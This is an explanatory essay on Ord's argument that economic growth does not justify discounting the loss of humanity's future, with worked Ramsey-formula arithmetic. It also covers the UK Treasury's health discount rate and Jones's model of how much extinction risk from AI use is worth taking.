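# Ord's argument that growth discounting cannot dismiss existential risk

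## Discounting and the objection to prioritizing existential risk

Economists give future benefits less weight because they expect people to be richer. In Appendix A of *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this discount applies to money and what it buys, not to wellbeing. In his view, economic growth therefore gives no reason to treat the loss of humanity's future as a small matter.

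Ord's argument concerns existential catastrophes, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a collapse of civilization with no possible recovery is another. Convergence Analysis, in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, quotes Ord's explanation that the word "humanity" is not meant to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*. Such a catastrophe would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but much of the case for prioritizing it over other disasters rests on the future that would be lost. Ord writes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that although the danger may lie in the near future, the expected value of reducing it scales with the size of humanity's long-term potential. If benefits centuries away count for almost nothing today, that case loses most of its force.

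### Present value and diminishing marginal utility

Economists compare benefits that arrive at different dates by converting them into present values. A benefit's present value is the amount today that would be just as good. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which present value falls as a benefit is delayed. If r is constant and compounds continuously, one unit of benefit t years away has a present value of exp(−rt) units.

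This number shrinks quickly. At 3% a year, it is well below a tenth after one century and practically zero after two, as Greaves (2017) points out in *Discounting for Public Policy*, a survey of the debate. Small differences in the rate also change the result greatly. In the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern used a rate of 1.4% and William Nordhaus used 5%, and Greaves traces almost all of their disagreement about how much to spend on cutting emissions to that gap. A hundred years from now, $1,000 of damage counts as about $247 today at Stern's rate and less than $7 at Nordhaus's.

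The US government's social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide, has varied in the same way. According to a Cato Institute article from winter 2025–26, it fell from $42 under President Obama to $7 or less in President Trump's first term, then rose to $190 under President Biden, and much of the change came from the choice of discount rate.

One reason to count a later benefit for less is that people may be richer by then, and an extra dollar does less good to someone who already has many. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Utility is a measure of wellbeing, as distinct from the money or goods that produce it, and marginal utility is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, illustrates the pattern with a small made-up table. A family's utility rises from 2 to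 3 when its yearly income rises by £50, from £150 to £200. At the top of the table, going from 7 to 8 takes sixty times as much extra income, an increase from £2,000 to £5,000.

It is important to distinguish discounting future consumption from discounting future utility. A medical student who expects to earn five times as much in ten years would sensibly prefer £100 now to £100 then, and perhaps to £200 then. In doing so, she discounts her future consumption. But she need not discount her future utility by caring any less about how her life will be going in ten years, and a toothache then would be just as bad as a toothache now.

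Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, distinguished the discount rate for money from the discount rate for utility. Someone who can borrow or lend at an interest rate r must value £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year equally, because they can swap one for the other. Their discount rate for money is therefore r. Their discount rate for utility may be quite different, because how much an extra pound matters to them changes with their spending.

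Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, explains the distinction in terms of the return a policy must earn to leave the world no worse overall. The consumption discount rate is the return required when a policy takes away one dollar of consumption today and gives some consumption back next year. The utility discount rate is the return required when a policy takes away one unit of wellbeing today and gives some wellbeing back next year. The two rates usually differ. When economists refer to "the social discount rate" without qualification, they usually mean the consumption discount rate.

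### The Ramsey formula

The standard rule for the consumption rate is the Ramsey formula:

r = δ + ηg

The growth rate, g, is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Consumption includes all goods and services, which economic models commonly combine into a single dollar figure. The growth rate is the most straightforwardly empirical term in the formula, though forecasts of growth over centuries are very uncertain.

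The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If u(c) is the utility that a person gets from consuming c, then u′(c) is their marginal utility, u″(c) is the rate at which marginal utility changes as c rises, and

η = −c · u″(c) / u′(c).

Economists commonly treat η as a constant, which makes marginal utility proportional to 1/c^η. If η is 0, an extra dollar does the same good for everyone. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for a person with twice the consumption, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

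The growth term is ηg, which official British guidance calls the wealth effect. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1, an extra unit of consumption does about 2% less good with each year of delay, because the person who receives it is 2% richer.

The remaining rate, δ, covers everything else in the discount rate. Greaves and Kelleher both call δ the rate of pure time preference, but writers use the letter for two different things, which can be separated as δ = ρ + h. Pure time preference, ρ, gives wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. The catastrophe rate, h, is the yearly chance that some disaster prevents the future benefit from existing. A bridge does no good if nobody will be there to use it, and a sensible appraisal allows for that possibility. Stern's δ of 0.1% a year consisted entirely of h. Greaves lists it in a table with other authors' values of δ and adds a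 note that it stands for existential risk, not pure time preference.

A positive ρ is an ethical judgement that people have argued over for a century, whereas a positive h is an estimate of a probability. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* reports that many consider h the least controversial part of the social discount rate. Ord's later essay *Robust Longterm Comparisons* describes ρ as what remains after allowing for richer recipients, benefits that may never arrive, and the chance that the whole society has ceased to exist.

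The formula is named after Ramsey, but Beard and Kaczmarek note that it does not appear in his 1928 paper. Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He answered that the rate of saving multiplied by the marginal utility of money should equal the amount by which the nation's present enjoyment falls short of the highest level it could ever reach, which he called Bliss. In his made-up table, Bliss is 8, so a family with £500 a year should spend about £200, which gives a utility of 3, and save about £300. At that level of spending, an extra pound adds roughly one-sixtieth of a unit of utility. Multiplying this by the 300 pounds saved gives 5, the difference between 3 and 8. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

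For most of the paper, Ramsey declined on ethical grounds to discount utility, but the later pages add a constant utility discount rate to see what changes. Ramsey found that on the best path, the marginal utility of consumption falls at a yearly rate equal to the interest rate minus the utility discount rate. Rearranging this gives the modern formula, in which the interest rate equals the utility discount rate, δ, plus the rate at which marginal utility falls, ηg.

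Ramsey also had to assume that the community would last forever with a constant population, and that no misfortune would destroy its savings. He called the possibility of future wars and earthquakes the most serious factor he had neglected.

Gaspard (2009), in *Ramsey's theory of National Saving*, writes that Ramsey's paper convinced few of the Cambridge economists of the 1930s and then lay forgotten for about thirty-five years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) attributes this neglect more to timing than to the difficult mathematics, since unemployment was the urgent problem during the Great Depression and Ramsey's model assumed full employment. By the early 1960s the paper had become the natural starting point for the economics of the long run, and its reasoning then spread to the appraisal of public investment and later to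 climate policy.

### The objection

Governments and their advisers routinely use positive discount rates. Frank Partnoy reported in *Wait* (2012) that the US Office of Management and Budget had for two decades set a base rate of 7% for public investments and regulations, while other parts of the federal government used rates closer to 1%. These rates apply to roads, dams and pollution rules, which compete for the same money. Anyone who wants to spend public money on preventing extinction seems to need to explain why that spending should be exempt from discounting.

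The complaint that positive rates are unfair to people born later may be a good one against ρ, but it does not apply to the growth term. Someone can hold that a unit of wellbeing matters as much in 2500 as it does today and still give less weight to a dollar in 2500, for the same reason that they would rather give a dollar to a poor neighbour than to a rich one. Greaves observes that sacrifices for future generations differ in this way from sacrifices for the global poor, since people who save for the future are giving things up for others who will already be richer than they are.

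Nordhaus described η as a measure of aversion to inequality between generations. In an exchange that Beard and Kaczmarek quote, Stern and Taylor replied that anyone who accepts a high η should also apply it within the present generation. With η at 3, a transfer from a wealthy person to someone with a fifth of their resources would do good on balance even if over 99% of the money were lost in transit. This is a fair point about consistency and a reason to be suspicious of very high values of η. However, it does not rule out the growth term at lower values, and an egalitarian might well accept the implication about transfers.

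Much of the discount rate often comes from growth. Stern is the clearest example, because he refused to discount for time alone and still had a total rate of 1.4%. His δ of 0.1% was entirely for the risk of catastrophe, and the other 1.3 percentage points came from growth. In *Rationality*, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly describes a 3% rate as assuming that knowledge and prosperity will grow, and as leaving most of the sacrifice to generations that can better afford it. So someone who rejects pure time preference still seems to end up discounting the far future heavily.

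Here is how heavily, with middling numbers. Let δ be 0.5% a year, η be 1 and g be 2% a year. Then

r = 0.5% + 1 × 2% = 2.5% a year.

Now consider a million units of benefit that will arrive 500 years from now. Their present value is

1,000,000 × exp(−0.025 × 500) = 1,000,000 × exp(−12.5) ≈ 3.7 units.

A policy that cost four units today to secure that million would fail the test. This result depends mostly on the growth assumption, which is bold. If consumption per person grows at 2% for 500 years, it ends up about 22,000 times as high as it began. But if people do become that rich, it is hard to deny that one more unit of consumption will mean very little to them.

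At a 2.5% discount rate, the length of the future adds little to the value of reducing existential risk unless the benefits grow very quickly. Each further century of delay divides present value by about 12, so the benefits would have to grow twelvefold every century for their present value to stay the same. If they instead stay at one unit a year forever, their total present value is 1/0.025, or 40 units, the same as 40 years of benefits with no discounting. Everything after the year 500, including the millions of years that defenders of existential risk reduction point to, contributes about 0.00015 of a unit, which is what the stream of benefits delivers in its first 78 minutes.

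The units in all of these sums are units of consumption. The sums leave open whether anyone may put human lives in their place.

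## Ord's argument that the growth term does not apply

Ord's answer is that nobody may. He accepts the Ramsey formula, and he can grant that future people will be richer. What he rejects in Appendix A is the use of the growth term on a benefit that does not consist of money. The argument runs as follows:

1. The growth term corrects for a single fact: extra money, and the things that money easily buys, do less good for people who are already rich.
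2. Avoiding an existential catastrophe does not hand future people extra money. It determines how well their lives go, and whether they live at all.
3. There is therefore nothing for the growth term to correct, and its value here is zero.
4. The Ramsey formula then leaves r = δ.

Ord writes that "the ηg term is applicable only when discounting monetary benefits". He adds that growth, if anything, raises the stakes, because the richer people are, "the more they would benefit from avoiding ruin or oblivion". The numbered argument does not depend on this remark, since the growth term would still be zero if wealth made no difference to how much people had to lose.

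### Earlier statements of the distinction

The idea is older than Ord's book. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), the philosopher Derek Parfit rejected six arguments for discounting future costs and benefits, including the argument that our successors will be better off. He replied that the reason for discounting would then be the recipient's wealth, not the date. Some of our successors may be poorer than we are, and the argument does not apply to them. Parfit returned to the subject in 1992 with the economist Tyler Cowen. In *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007), Cowen wrote that we can discount for wealth without a separate discount rate for time.

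Broome (1994), in *Discounting the Future*, thought economists and philosophers were mostly talking past each other. Economists discount commodities, the goods people buy and sell, while the philosophers who object are usually thinking of wellbeing.

Broome also explains why economists deal in commodities. The direct way to judge a policy would be to work out how well off each person would be at each time, including people who will exist only if the government adopts the policy, and then combine these into one value. Nobody can do that in practice, so economists use prices instead. If an hour of labour pays $10 and a bottle of wine costs $5, someone who is content with their working hours and the amount of wine they have must value one more hour of leisure about as much as two more bottles. A project that turns an hour of labour into three bottles then looks like a good idea.

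The work is a good idea if the people who do it get the wine. If other people drink the wine, prices are not enough to decide whether the work is worthwhile. They show how each person ranks wine against leisure, but not how one person's wine compares with another person's lost leisure. Relying on prices is much less justified for extinction, because there is no market in which people who would otherwise never live can bid for their existence. Broome concludes that there is only a severely limited case for discounting even commodities.

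Later philosophical work on climate policy applied the distinction to deaths from famine, disease and heat. People do not become more willing to die early as they get richer, so growth is no reason to give such deaths less weight. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, note that joy and sadness, unlike money, do not have diminishing marginal utility. If we could save either one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred, they think we should clearly save the two.

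Even people who know the Ramsey formula can overlook this. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger that it will help someone engineer a deadly virus. The result depends heavily on what the long-run future is worth. Under the more pessimistic of two sets of risk forecasts, one version of the model implies that faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare.

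In an online discussion of the report, one commenter wrote that concern for the distant future is no real objection to discounting, because most of a typical discount rate comes from the growth adjustment. After another reader replied with Ord's passage, the commenter conceded that the growth adjustment does not apply to saving people from extinction.

### Why growth cancels out in the Ramsey model

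The argument so far has been verbal, but it also holds inside the mathematics that the Ramsey formula comes from. In his later essay, Ord writes the value of the whole future as

V = ∫ d(t) · n(t) · u(t) dt.

Here n(t) is the number of people alive at time t, u(t) is the wellbeing of a representative person, and d(t) is the weight given to wellbeing at that time. Extinction reduces n(t) to zero, so later times add nothing to the sum. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, gives almost the same expression as the one most of the economic literature uses. It has no growth term, and growth enters only by raising u(t).

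To get the Ramsey formula, let d(t) be exp(−δt) and let wellbeing depend on consumption, so that u(t) is u(c_t). Now give someone at time t one extra unit of consumption. This adds

exp(−δt) · u′(c_t)

to the total. If consumption grows at g and η is constant, u′(c_t) falls at a rate of ηg a year, so the extra unit loses weight at δ + ηg.

Next, add a year of life at time t instead. This adds

exp(−δt) · u(c_t).

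The formula now contains u, the level of wellbeing, instead of u′, the gain from a little more consumption. Rising wealth lowers u′ but not u.

An economist might prefer to keep everything in money. That works too, as long as the money value of a life-year changes with wealth. At time t it is u(c_t)/u′(c_t), the utility of the year divided by the utility of one more unit of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they get more out of the year and less out of the extra unit. Discounting it to the present at the full rate, growth term included, gives

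exp(−δt) · [u′(c_t)/u′(c_0)] · [u(c_t)/u′(c_t)] = exp(−δt) · u(c_t)/u′(c_0).

The two copies of u′(c_t) cancel, and the growth term goes with them. All that remains of the discount rate is δ.

Suppose a year of life is worth $100,000 today and, as before, δ is 0.5%, η is 1 and growth is 2% for 500 years. People end up 22,000 times as rich, so a dollar does them 1/22,000 as much good. A year of life as good as one today is then worth about $2.2 billion. Discounting that at the full 2.5% gives about $8,200 today, the same as discounting the original $100,000 at 0.5%. The error is to discount at 2.5% while leaving the value of a life-year at $100,000, which gives 37 cents.

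The same correction applies to the million units of benefit that had a present value of only 3.7. If they are life-years of unchanged quality, they count as

1,000,000 × exp(−0.005 × 500) = 1,000,000 × exp(−2.5) ≈ 82,000 life-years.

This is 22,000 times the earlier figure, the same factor by which consumption grew.

Dropping the growth term matters less for a benefit that continues forever. One life-year every year is then worth 1/0.005, or 200 life-years, up from 40 with the growth term. Greaves and colleagues give an example of how this affects a real decision. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids would cut the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. With an expected 100 trillion people still to come, the system would save 50 million lives on average, at $400 each.

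Their calculation does not use discounting. If 100 million people begin their lives each year and δ is 0.5%, the whole future counts as 20 billion lives, and the cost rises to $2 million per life. Wrongly including the growth term raises it further to $10 million. This fivefold increase is significant, but much smaller than the 5,000-fold increase from δ alone.

### Whether richer people have more to lose

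The figure of 82,000 is based on the assumption that life in 500 years is no better than life now. As Ord's extra remark implies, if growth makes life better, the figure should be higher, by an amount that depends on η.

Suppose η is 1 and people today value a year of life at five times what they consume in a year. On a scale where a year of life today has a utility of 5, a later year has a utility of 5 plus the natural logarithm of how many times richer people have become. After 500 years of 2% growth, that is 15. A life-year at that point is then three times as good as a present one, and the million count as about 246,000.

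If η is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With η at 2 and the same starting point, the utility of a year is 6 minus 1/x, where x is consumption as a multiple of today's, so it starts at 5 and never reaches 6. Future lives are therefore at most a fifth better than ours, however rich people become, and the million life-years count as at most 98,500. Richer people do have more to lose in this model, but the extra loss is small.

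The growth term still does not apply if utility has a ceiling. Raising η from 1 to 2 imposes one and makes the Ramsey rate 4.5%, so a million units of consumption in 500 years are worth less than a thousandth of a unit today. But life-years are still discounted at only 0.5% a year. Their money value rises faster than when η is 1, because extra consumption becomes nearly useless as people get richer. When people are ten times as rich as today, a year of life is worth 59 times their yearly consumption, compared with five times today.

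Clancy describes economic models in which this leads growing societies to shift effort from getting richer to staying alive, and the shift is larger the faster marginal utility falls. Clancy cites the rising share of spending and research that goes to health as evidence that rich countries are already making this shift. The evidence is only correlational, but it fits the idea that wealth makes safety more valuable.

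η also has an ethical reading, which challenges Ord's first premise more directly. Ord treats the falling usefulness of money as the only justification for the growth term. Parfit mentions a second possible reason, that an equal benefit may matter less morally when it goes to someone better off. Prioritarians hold this view, and for them growth might seem to reduce the weight of future wellbeing as well as future money.

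Prioritarians do give less weight to small improvements in the lives of people who are already doing well. But they still place more value on a whole year of life the better that year is, although the value rises more and more slowly. The same terms cancel if we replace u in the derivation with a function f(u) that rises in this way. A prioritarian who counts additional lives at all has no reason to count a rich person's year of life for less than a poor person's.

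### A formula for small changes

An economist could object that Ord is misusing the formula. The consumption discount rate is meant for small changes to a consumption path that otherwise continues as before, but extinction ends the path. If the formula doesn't apply to extinction at all, it makes little sense to set one term to zero and keep the rest.

This is a fair criticism of how Ord puts the point, but it weakens his opponents' case more than his. They need the 2.5% rate to apply to extinction, and that rate comes from u′, which does not measure the value of a whole life. Ord can drop the Ramsey formula and use the integral for V, which allows for a population that falls to zero and still weights future wellbeing by exp(−δt).

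Moving from small changes to whole lives requires an extra piece of information. A common choice for the utility function, which Kelleher also uses, is c^(1−η)/(1−η). When η is 2, this equals −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. This does not matter for ordinary policies, because adding a constant to everyone's utility does not change the comparison between two paths with the same population. But it does matter for extinction, because the function, taken literally, implies that every life is worse than no life and that extinction would be an improvement.

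Someone therefore has to decide where zero is. Ord puts it at the level where a person would be indifferent to having a period at that level added to their life. How far above zero future people will be is a substantive question that choosing a discount rate cannot settle.

### Spending now or later

Even if future lives keep their full weight, money spent on preventing extinction today can't be invested. At 5% interest, $1 million becomes about $11.5 million in 50 years, which might pay for a lot more prevention.

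Moller (2006) sets out an argument of this kind about aid to poor countries, mainly to explain it rather than defend it. The argument assumes that future lives count as much as present ones, that there will still be people to save later, that saving them will get cheaper, and that we can increase our wealth in the meantime. Given these assumptions, it is hard to deny that we should invest now and help later. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley likewise suggest that people who care about the long run could put money in a fund and wait for a good opportunity.

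Moller's argument about timing is a serious one, and the growth term properly applies to it because the costs on both sides are money. If a shelter costs $1 billion whenever we build it, the sacrifice is smaller for a richer generation. But the argument does not show that the loss of the future matters less, and it is weaker for extinction than for aid because it assumes that there will still be people to help after the wait. Money saved until 2080 cannot reduce the risk of extinction in the 2030s. The case for waiting is better for a danger far in the future, such as an asteroid that will not arrive for two centuries.

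Parfit had already separated the two questions with an example about birth defects. Suppose a policy might cause genetic deformities, and some sum of money would fully compensate each affected child. A deformity in twenty years is then cheaper to compensate than one next year, because we can set aside less money now and let it grow. This is a reason to worry less about the later deformity only if we will actually pay the compensation. Otherwise, the later deformity is just as bad as the earlier one. The same reason cannot apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate.

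Kelleher describes a setting in which discounting at market interest rates is reasonable. In it, a government wants to tax pollution by the amount that people harmed in the future would pay to avoid the harm. Some of these people will live a century from now and others two centuries from now, so the government has to use interest rates to convert their payments into today's money before adding them up. This is compatible with Ord's argument because the method discounts sums of money. If people in 2200 would pay more than we would to stay alive, the calculation includes that larger payment. But the method cannot include payments from people who would never exist.

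Whether reducing extinction risk is the best way to spend money is a separate question. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that it is not in standard population models. One could agree with them and still set the growth term to zero.

### People who would never exist

Some people hold what philosophers call a person-affecting view, that it is good to make people happier but not to create more happy people. On this view, extinction would be bad for those it killed, but the trillions who never came to exist would have lost nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley accept that the case for reducing extinction risk depends on rejecting views like this. They add that extinction might look good to someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness, or who expects most future lives to be bad.

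Ord's second premise assumes that the existence of future people is part of what is at stake. So does the integral for V, if it compares a future with people to one without. Greaves points out that the standard framework treats population as fixed, and that anyone who uses its value function to compare populations of different sizes is committed to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. Extinction is also a great loss on other views. For example, economists sometimes add up *average* wellbeing over time, and extinction cuts that sum short too.

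In *Appendix B* of the same book, Ord (2020) defends the premise separately. He argues that person-affecting views have trouble with lives full of suffering. Most people think it is good to avoid creating such lives, which is hard to explain if bringing someone into existence can never make the world better or worse. He concludes that preventing extinction remains imperative even after giving some weight to theories that are indifferent to it.

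People will continue to disagree about whether the existence of future people has value, but that disagreement has nothing to do with discounting. Someone who sees no value in it will see none even at a discount rate of zero. They should still care about everyone who is alive when the catastrophe comes, and the growth term does not apply to those deaths either.

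## Two applications: British health appraisal and economic models of AI risk

The British government already leaves growth out when it discounts lives in ordinary spending decisions. Officials weigh the costs and benefits of proposals using a manual called the Green Book. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) sets a discount rate of 3.5% for most effects and 1.5% for effects on health and life.

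### The health discount rate

The standard rate in February was the Ramsey formula with these numbers:

r = ρ + h + ηg = 0.5% + 1% + 1 × 2% = 3.5%.

The 1% is mostly an allowance for unpredictable disasters, though the Treasury also included a small premium because most projects bring greater benefits when the economy is doing well.

For health and life, the Treasury removed the 2% growth term from the discount rate and kept the rest. Its reason was that the wellbeing people get from additional years of life "will not decline as real incomes rise". This is very close to Ord's argument, though the Treasury's document is about ordinary public projects, not protecting the far future.

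After 30 years, the discount factor is 0.3563 at the standard rate and 0.6398 at the health rate. If a hospital will save 1,000 life-years in 30 years' time, they count as 640 today instead of 356. Both rates fall in steps after year 30, because the Treasury is less sure about the distant future, but the ratio between the two discount factors keeps growing. By year 125, a life-year counts as about 0.21 at the health rates and 0.027 at the standard ones.

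For projects lasting more than 50 years, the Treasury also required officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference. It cited Stern's view that pure time preference is ethically indefensible when present people gain at the expense of future ones. The repeat calculation kept the growth term, so a benefit 300 years away still counted for only 0.35% of its full value. Removing the growth term as well would raise that to about 15%.

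The health rate is good evidence that Ord's treatment of growth is not a special exemption for existential risk. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because HM Treasury was considering longer and healthier lives, not whether future generations exist. Since 2018, the Treasury has also limited present-value calculations to 125 years.

### The 2026 review

In June 2026, two economists whom the Treasury had commissioned to review its discount rates advised it to abolish the separate health rate. They objected to the accounting method rather than the principle behind it. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, describe the health rate as "not strictly incorrect" but say it makes appraisals harder to keep consistent across government. They would have officials convert each future year's health benefits into money at that year's value, then discount the money like any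 other benefit. If the money value of health rises by 2% a year, they expect "no material difference" from existing practice.

The arithmetic bears them out. After 30 years of 2% increases, a unit of health is worth 1.02^30, or about 1.81 times as much money as today. Discounting that at 3.5% gives

0.3563 × 1.81 ≈ 0.645,

which is within 1% of the health factor of 0.6398. This is the cancellation from the Ramsey model, carried out with official numbers.

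The method works only if officials raise the money value fast enough. If they leave it flat, the factor is 0.3563 and lives get the full growth discount. If they raise it by 1% a year, the factor is about 0.48 and lives still get roughly half of the growth discount.

Freeman and Groom suggest about 2% as an acceptable default but want researchers to measure how quickly people's willingness to pay for health rises with income. In the Ramsey model, the money value of a life-year of constant quality rises at exactly ηg, so a result lower than expected would be evidence that η is lower too, or that the model doesn't describe health spending well. An official who used the low figure to value health but kept a high η in the discount rate would unintentionally be discounting lives for growth.

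With the review's own numbers, such a mismatch could be small at first. The review recommends an η of 1.25 and a growth rate of 1.5%, which makes the growth term 1.875%. If officials let the value of health rise only in line with income, at 1.5% a year, the difference would reduce the weight of lives by about a tenth after 30 years and by more than five-sixths after 500 years.

For most projects, Freeman and Groom recommended a new headline rate of 3%. They started with ρ at 0.5%, added the growth term of 1.875%, and subtracted 0.5% because the possibility of a severe economic disaster makes saving more valuable. They rounded the result up to 2% after comparing it with other evidence, such as yields on inflation-linked government bonds. They then added one percentage point for risk, because a project that pays off mainly in good times provides money when people need it least. Apart from pure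 time preference and the rounding, every part of this rate is an adjustment for how useful extra money will be.

The same reasoning can favour projects that protect people in a pandemic or a major terrorist attack, because they deliver most of their benefits when society is in trouble and money is scarce. For these projects, which the review calls social insurance, Freeman and Groom recommended a discount rate of 1.5%, falling to 0.75% after 75 years. This reasoning applies to catastrophes that leave survivors, who may be much poorer than we are. It does not apply directly to extinction, which leaves no survivors for whom an extra pound could be especially valuable.

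Freeman and Groom also called for "explicit welfare analysis" instead of standard discount rates for projects lasting more than 125 years and for the largest and most complex ones. This means directly assessing how a project would affect people's wellbeing. One of their reasons is that a transformational project may change the economy's growth rate, which a standard discount rate takes as given. Extinction would end growth. Freeman and Groom had projects such as nuclear decommissioning in mind, but their advice supports using the integral for V to evaluate existential risk, rather than a discount rate designed for ordinary projects like roads.

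The Treasury announced in September that it would lower the headline rate (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026), and the Chancellor confirmed the cut to 3% in the Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

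### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Health appraisal usually compares small changes in how long people live, but economists have also modelled a choice that could lead to extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for the economic growth that advanced AI might bring.

In his simplest model, a society chooses how many years, T, to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10%, with continuous compounding, and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, all of the growth and all of the risk arrive at once. If people survive, they enjoy the higher consumption forever. With a constant population of N, expected utility is

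exp(−hT) · N · u(c)/δ, where c = c₀ · exp(gT).

Here h is the yearly extinction risk from using the AI, and c₀ is consumption today. N and δ multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect which T is best. A society that heavily discounts future wellbeing would therefore choose the same T as one that hardly discounts it.

The best choice depends on how much people value their lives compared with their consumption. Let v be the money value of a life-year divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI use raises consumption by a fraction g, but it also puts a life-year worth v years of consumption at risk with probability h. It is therefore worth continuing as long as

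h · v < g.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v starts at roughly 6. With g at 10% and h at 1%, people should keep using the AI until v reaches 10.

If η is 1, which economists call log utility, v rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. For v to go from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is exp(−0.4), or 67%. So in the model, it is optimal to accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction in exchange for a 55-fold increase in consumption.

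People should stop when the risk reaches one in three, although a single gamble for the same prize would be worth taking at a somewhat higher risk. With log utility, v is also the utility of a year of life, so utility rises from 6 to 10. The single gamble would break even at a 60% chance of survival, or a 40% risk of death, because 0.6 × 10 = 6. At the recommended stopping point, expected utility is 0.67 × 10, or 6.7, somewhat better than staying at 6.

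The result is very sensitive to h. If h is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice in the model is not to use the AI at all, because even the first year of use is too risky. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", and he aims to show which assumptions matter.

The value of η matters just as much. Utility has a ceiling when η is 2 or 3. If η is 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has risen by only 57%. The recommended period of AI use then falls from 40 years to 4.5, and the extinction risk falls to 4%. If η is 3, v reaches 10 after consumption has risen by 27%, the recommended period is 2.4 years, and the risk is 2%.

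The same high η that shrinks the value of future money in the Ramsey formula therefore makes people in Jones's model more careful about extinction. With a high η, extra consumption soon stops doing much good, so people have less reason to risk everyone's life for it.

### Ord's break-even rule

Ord noticed that the discount rate had dropped out of Jones's model and asked how far this result could be extended. Suppose the future has total value V, calculated with any weights on wellbeing at different times, and a technology would multiply everyone's utility by k at every date if humanity survives its development. The value of the future would then be kV, because the constant k comes outside the integral.

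If the chance of surviving is s, and extinction has a value of zero, the gamble breaks even when

s · k · V = V, so s = 1/k.

V cancels, so the answer does not depend on anything used to calculate V. Ord points out that this includes the discount rate, the future size of the population and any later risk of extinction, as long as the technology does not change them. The answer is also the same whether one adds up total or average wellbeing over time. In Jones's log-utility example, k is 10/6 and s is 60%.

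Under this rule, a technology that made life ten times better would be worth a 90% risk of extinction. Ord calls this "a little disconcerting", although he notes that it may just be what "ten times better" means. Making life ten times better is a demanding standard. With η at 2 and the starting values in Jones's model, even unlimited wealth could raise utility only from 6 to 7. The break-even chance of survival would then be 6/7, so no increase in consumption could justify a risk above about 14%.

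The discount rate matters again if the size of the improvement changes over time. In a second model, Jones lets consumption grow at 2% a year without AI, so people eventually become rich anyway and AI helps mainly by making this happen sooner. He also treats the extinction risk as a single gamble at the start and calculates the largest risk worth taking. He assumes a death rate of 1% a year and discounts future wellbeing by another 1% a year, after allowing for births. The table gives his results.

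| η | 10% growth | Immediate infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With η at 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half of the 14% in the simple model, because ordinary growth would have delivered half of the gain anyway, after discounting. A society that discounts less cares less about getting rich sooner, so it accepts less risk. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk for this kind of gain.

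The last column is the strongest evidence that Ord's argument does not always favour caution. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk with η at 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are measured "in the same units". The growth term must therefore be removed from both sides of the comparison.

He gives an example without discounting in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population doubles. A total utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for this, which follows from the same break-even rule with k = 2. Someone who cares only about average wellbeing at each moment would not, because the extra value comes from having more people alive at once.

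Both models leave out important options, including spending money on safety and waiting until the technology is less dangerous. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and would accept less risk than his figures imply.

### When delay is an option

Ord's rule compares taking a gamble now with never taking it, but the people most worried about AI usually want to develop it more slowly and carefully. Ord compares the situation to paying a million dollars for a bottle of water when dying of thirst, which may be worth it, but not if a nearby shop sells water for a dollar.

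The choice between going ahead and waiting does depend on the discount rate, as Ord acknowledges. To see why, suppose a technology would raise utility permanently from 6 to 10, and developing it today carries a 10% risk of extinction. Waiting would reduce the risk to 5%, and life would stay as it is in the meantime. Developing it now is worth 0.9 × 10/6, or 1.5 times the value of the present path. Waiting D years is worth

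1 + exp(−δD) · (0.95 × 10/6 − 1).

The two are equal when exp(−δD) is about 0.86. If δ is 0.5% a year, it is worth waiting up to 31 years for the safer version. If δ is 2%, the limit is less than eight years. Neither limit depends on the growth term.

### Fast growth and the size of the loss

The mistake of applying the growth term to lives is easier to see when growth is rapid. Suppose, in an example not taken from Jones or Ord, that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year for 50 years and η is 1. The growth term alone would then shrink a loss at the end of that period by a factor of exp(5), or about 150. With 2% growth, the factor would be less than 3. Anyone who applied the growth term to lives would have to conclude that human extinction matters less if AI makes people richer.

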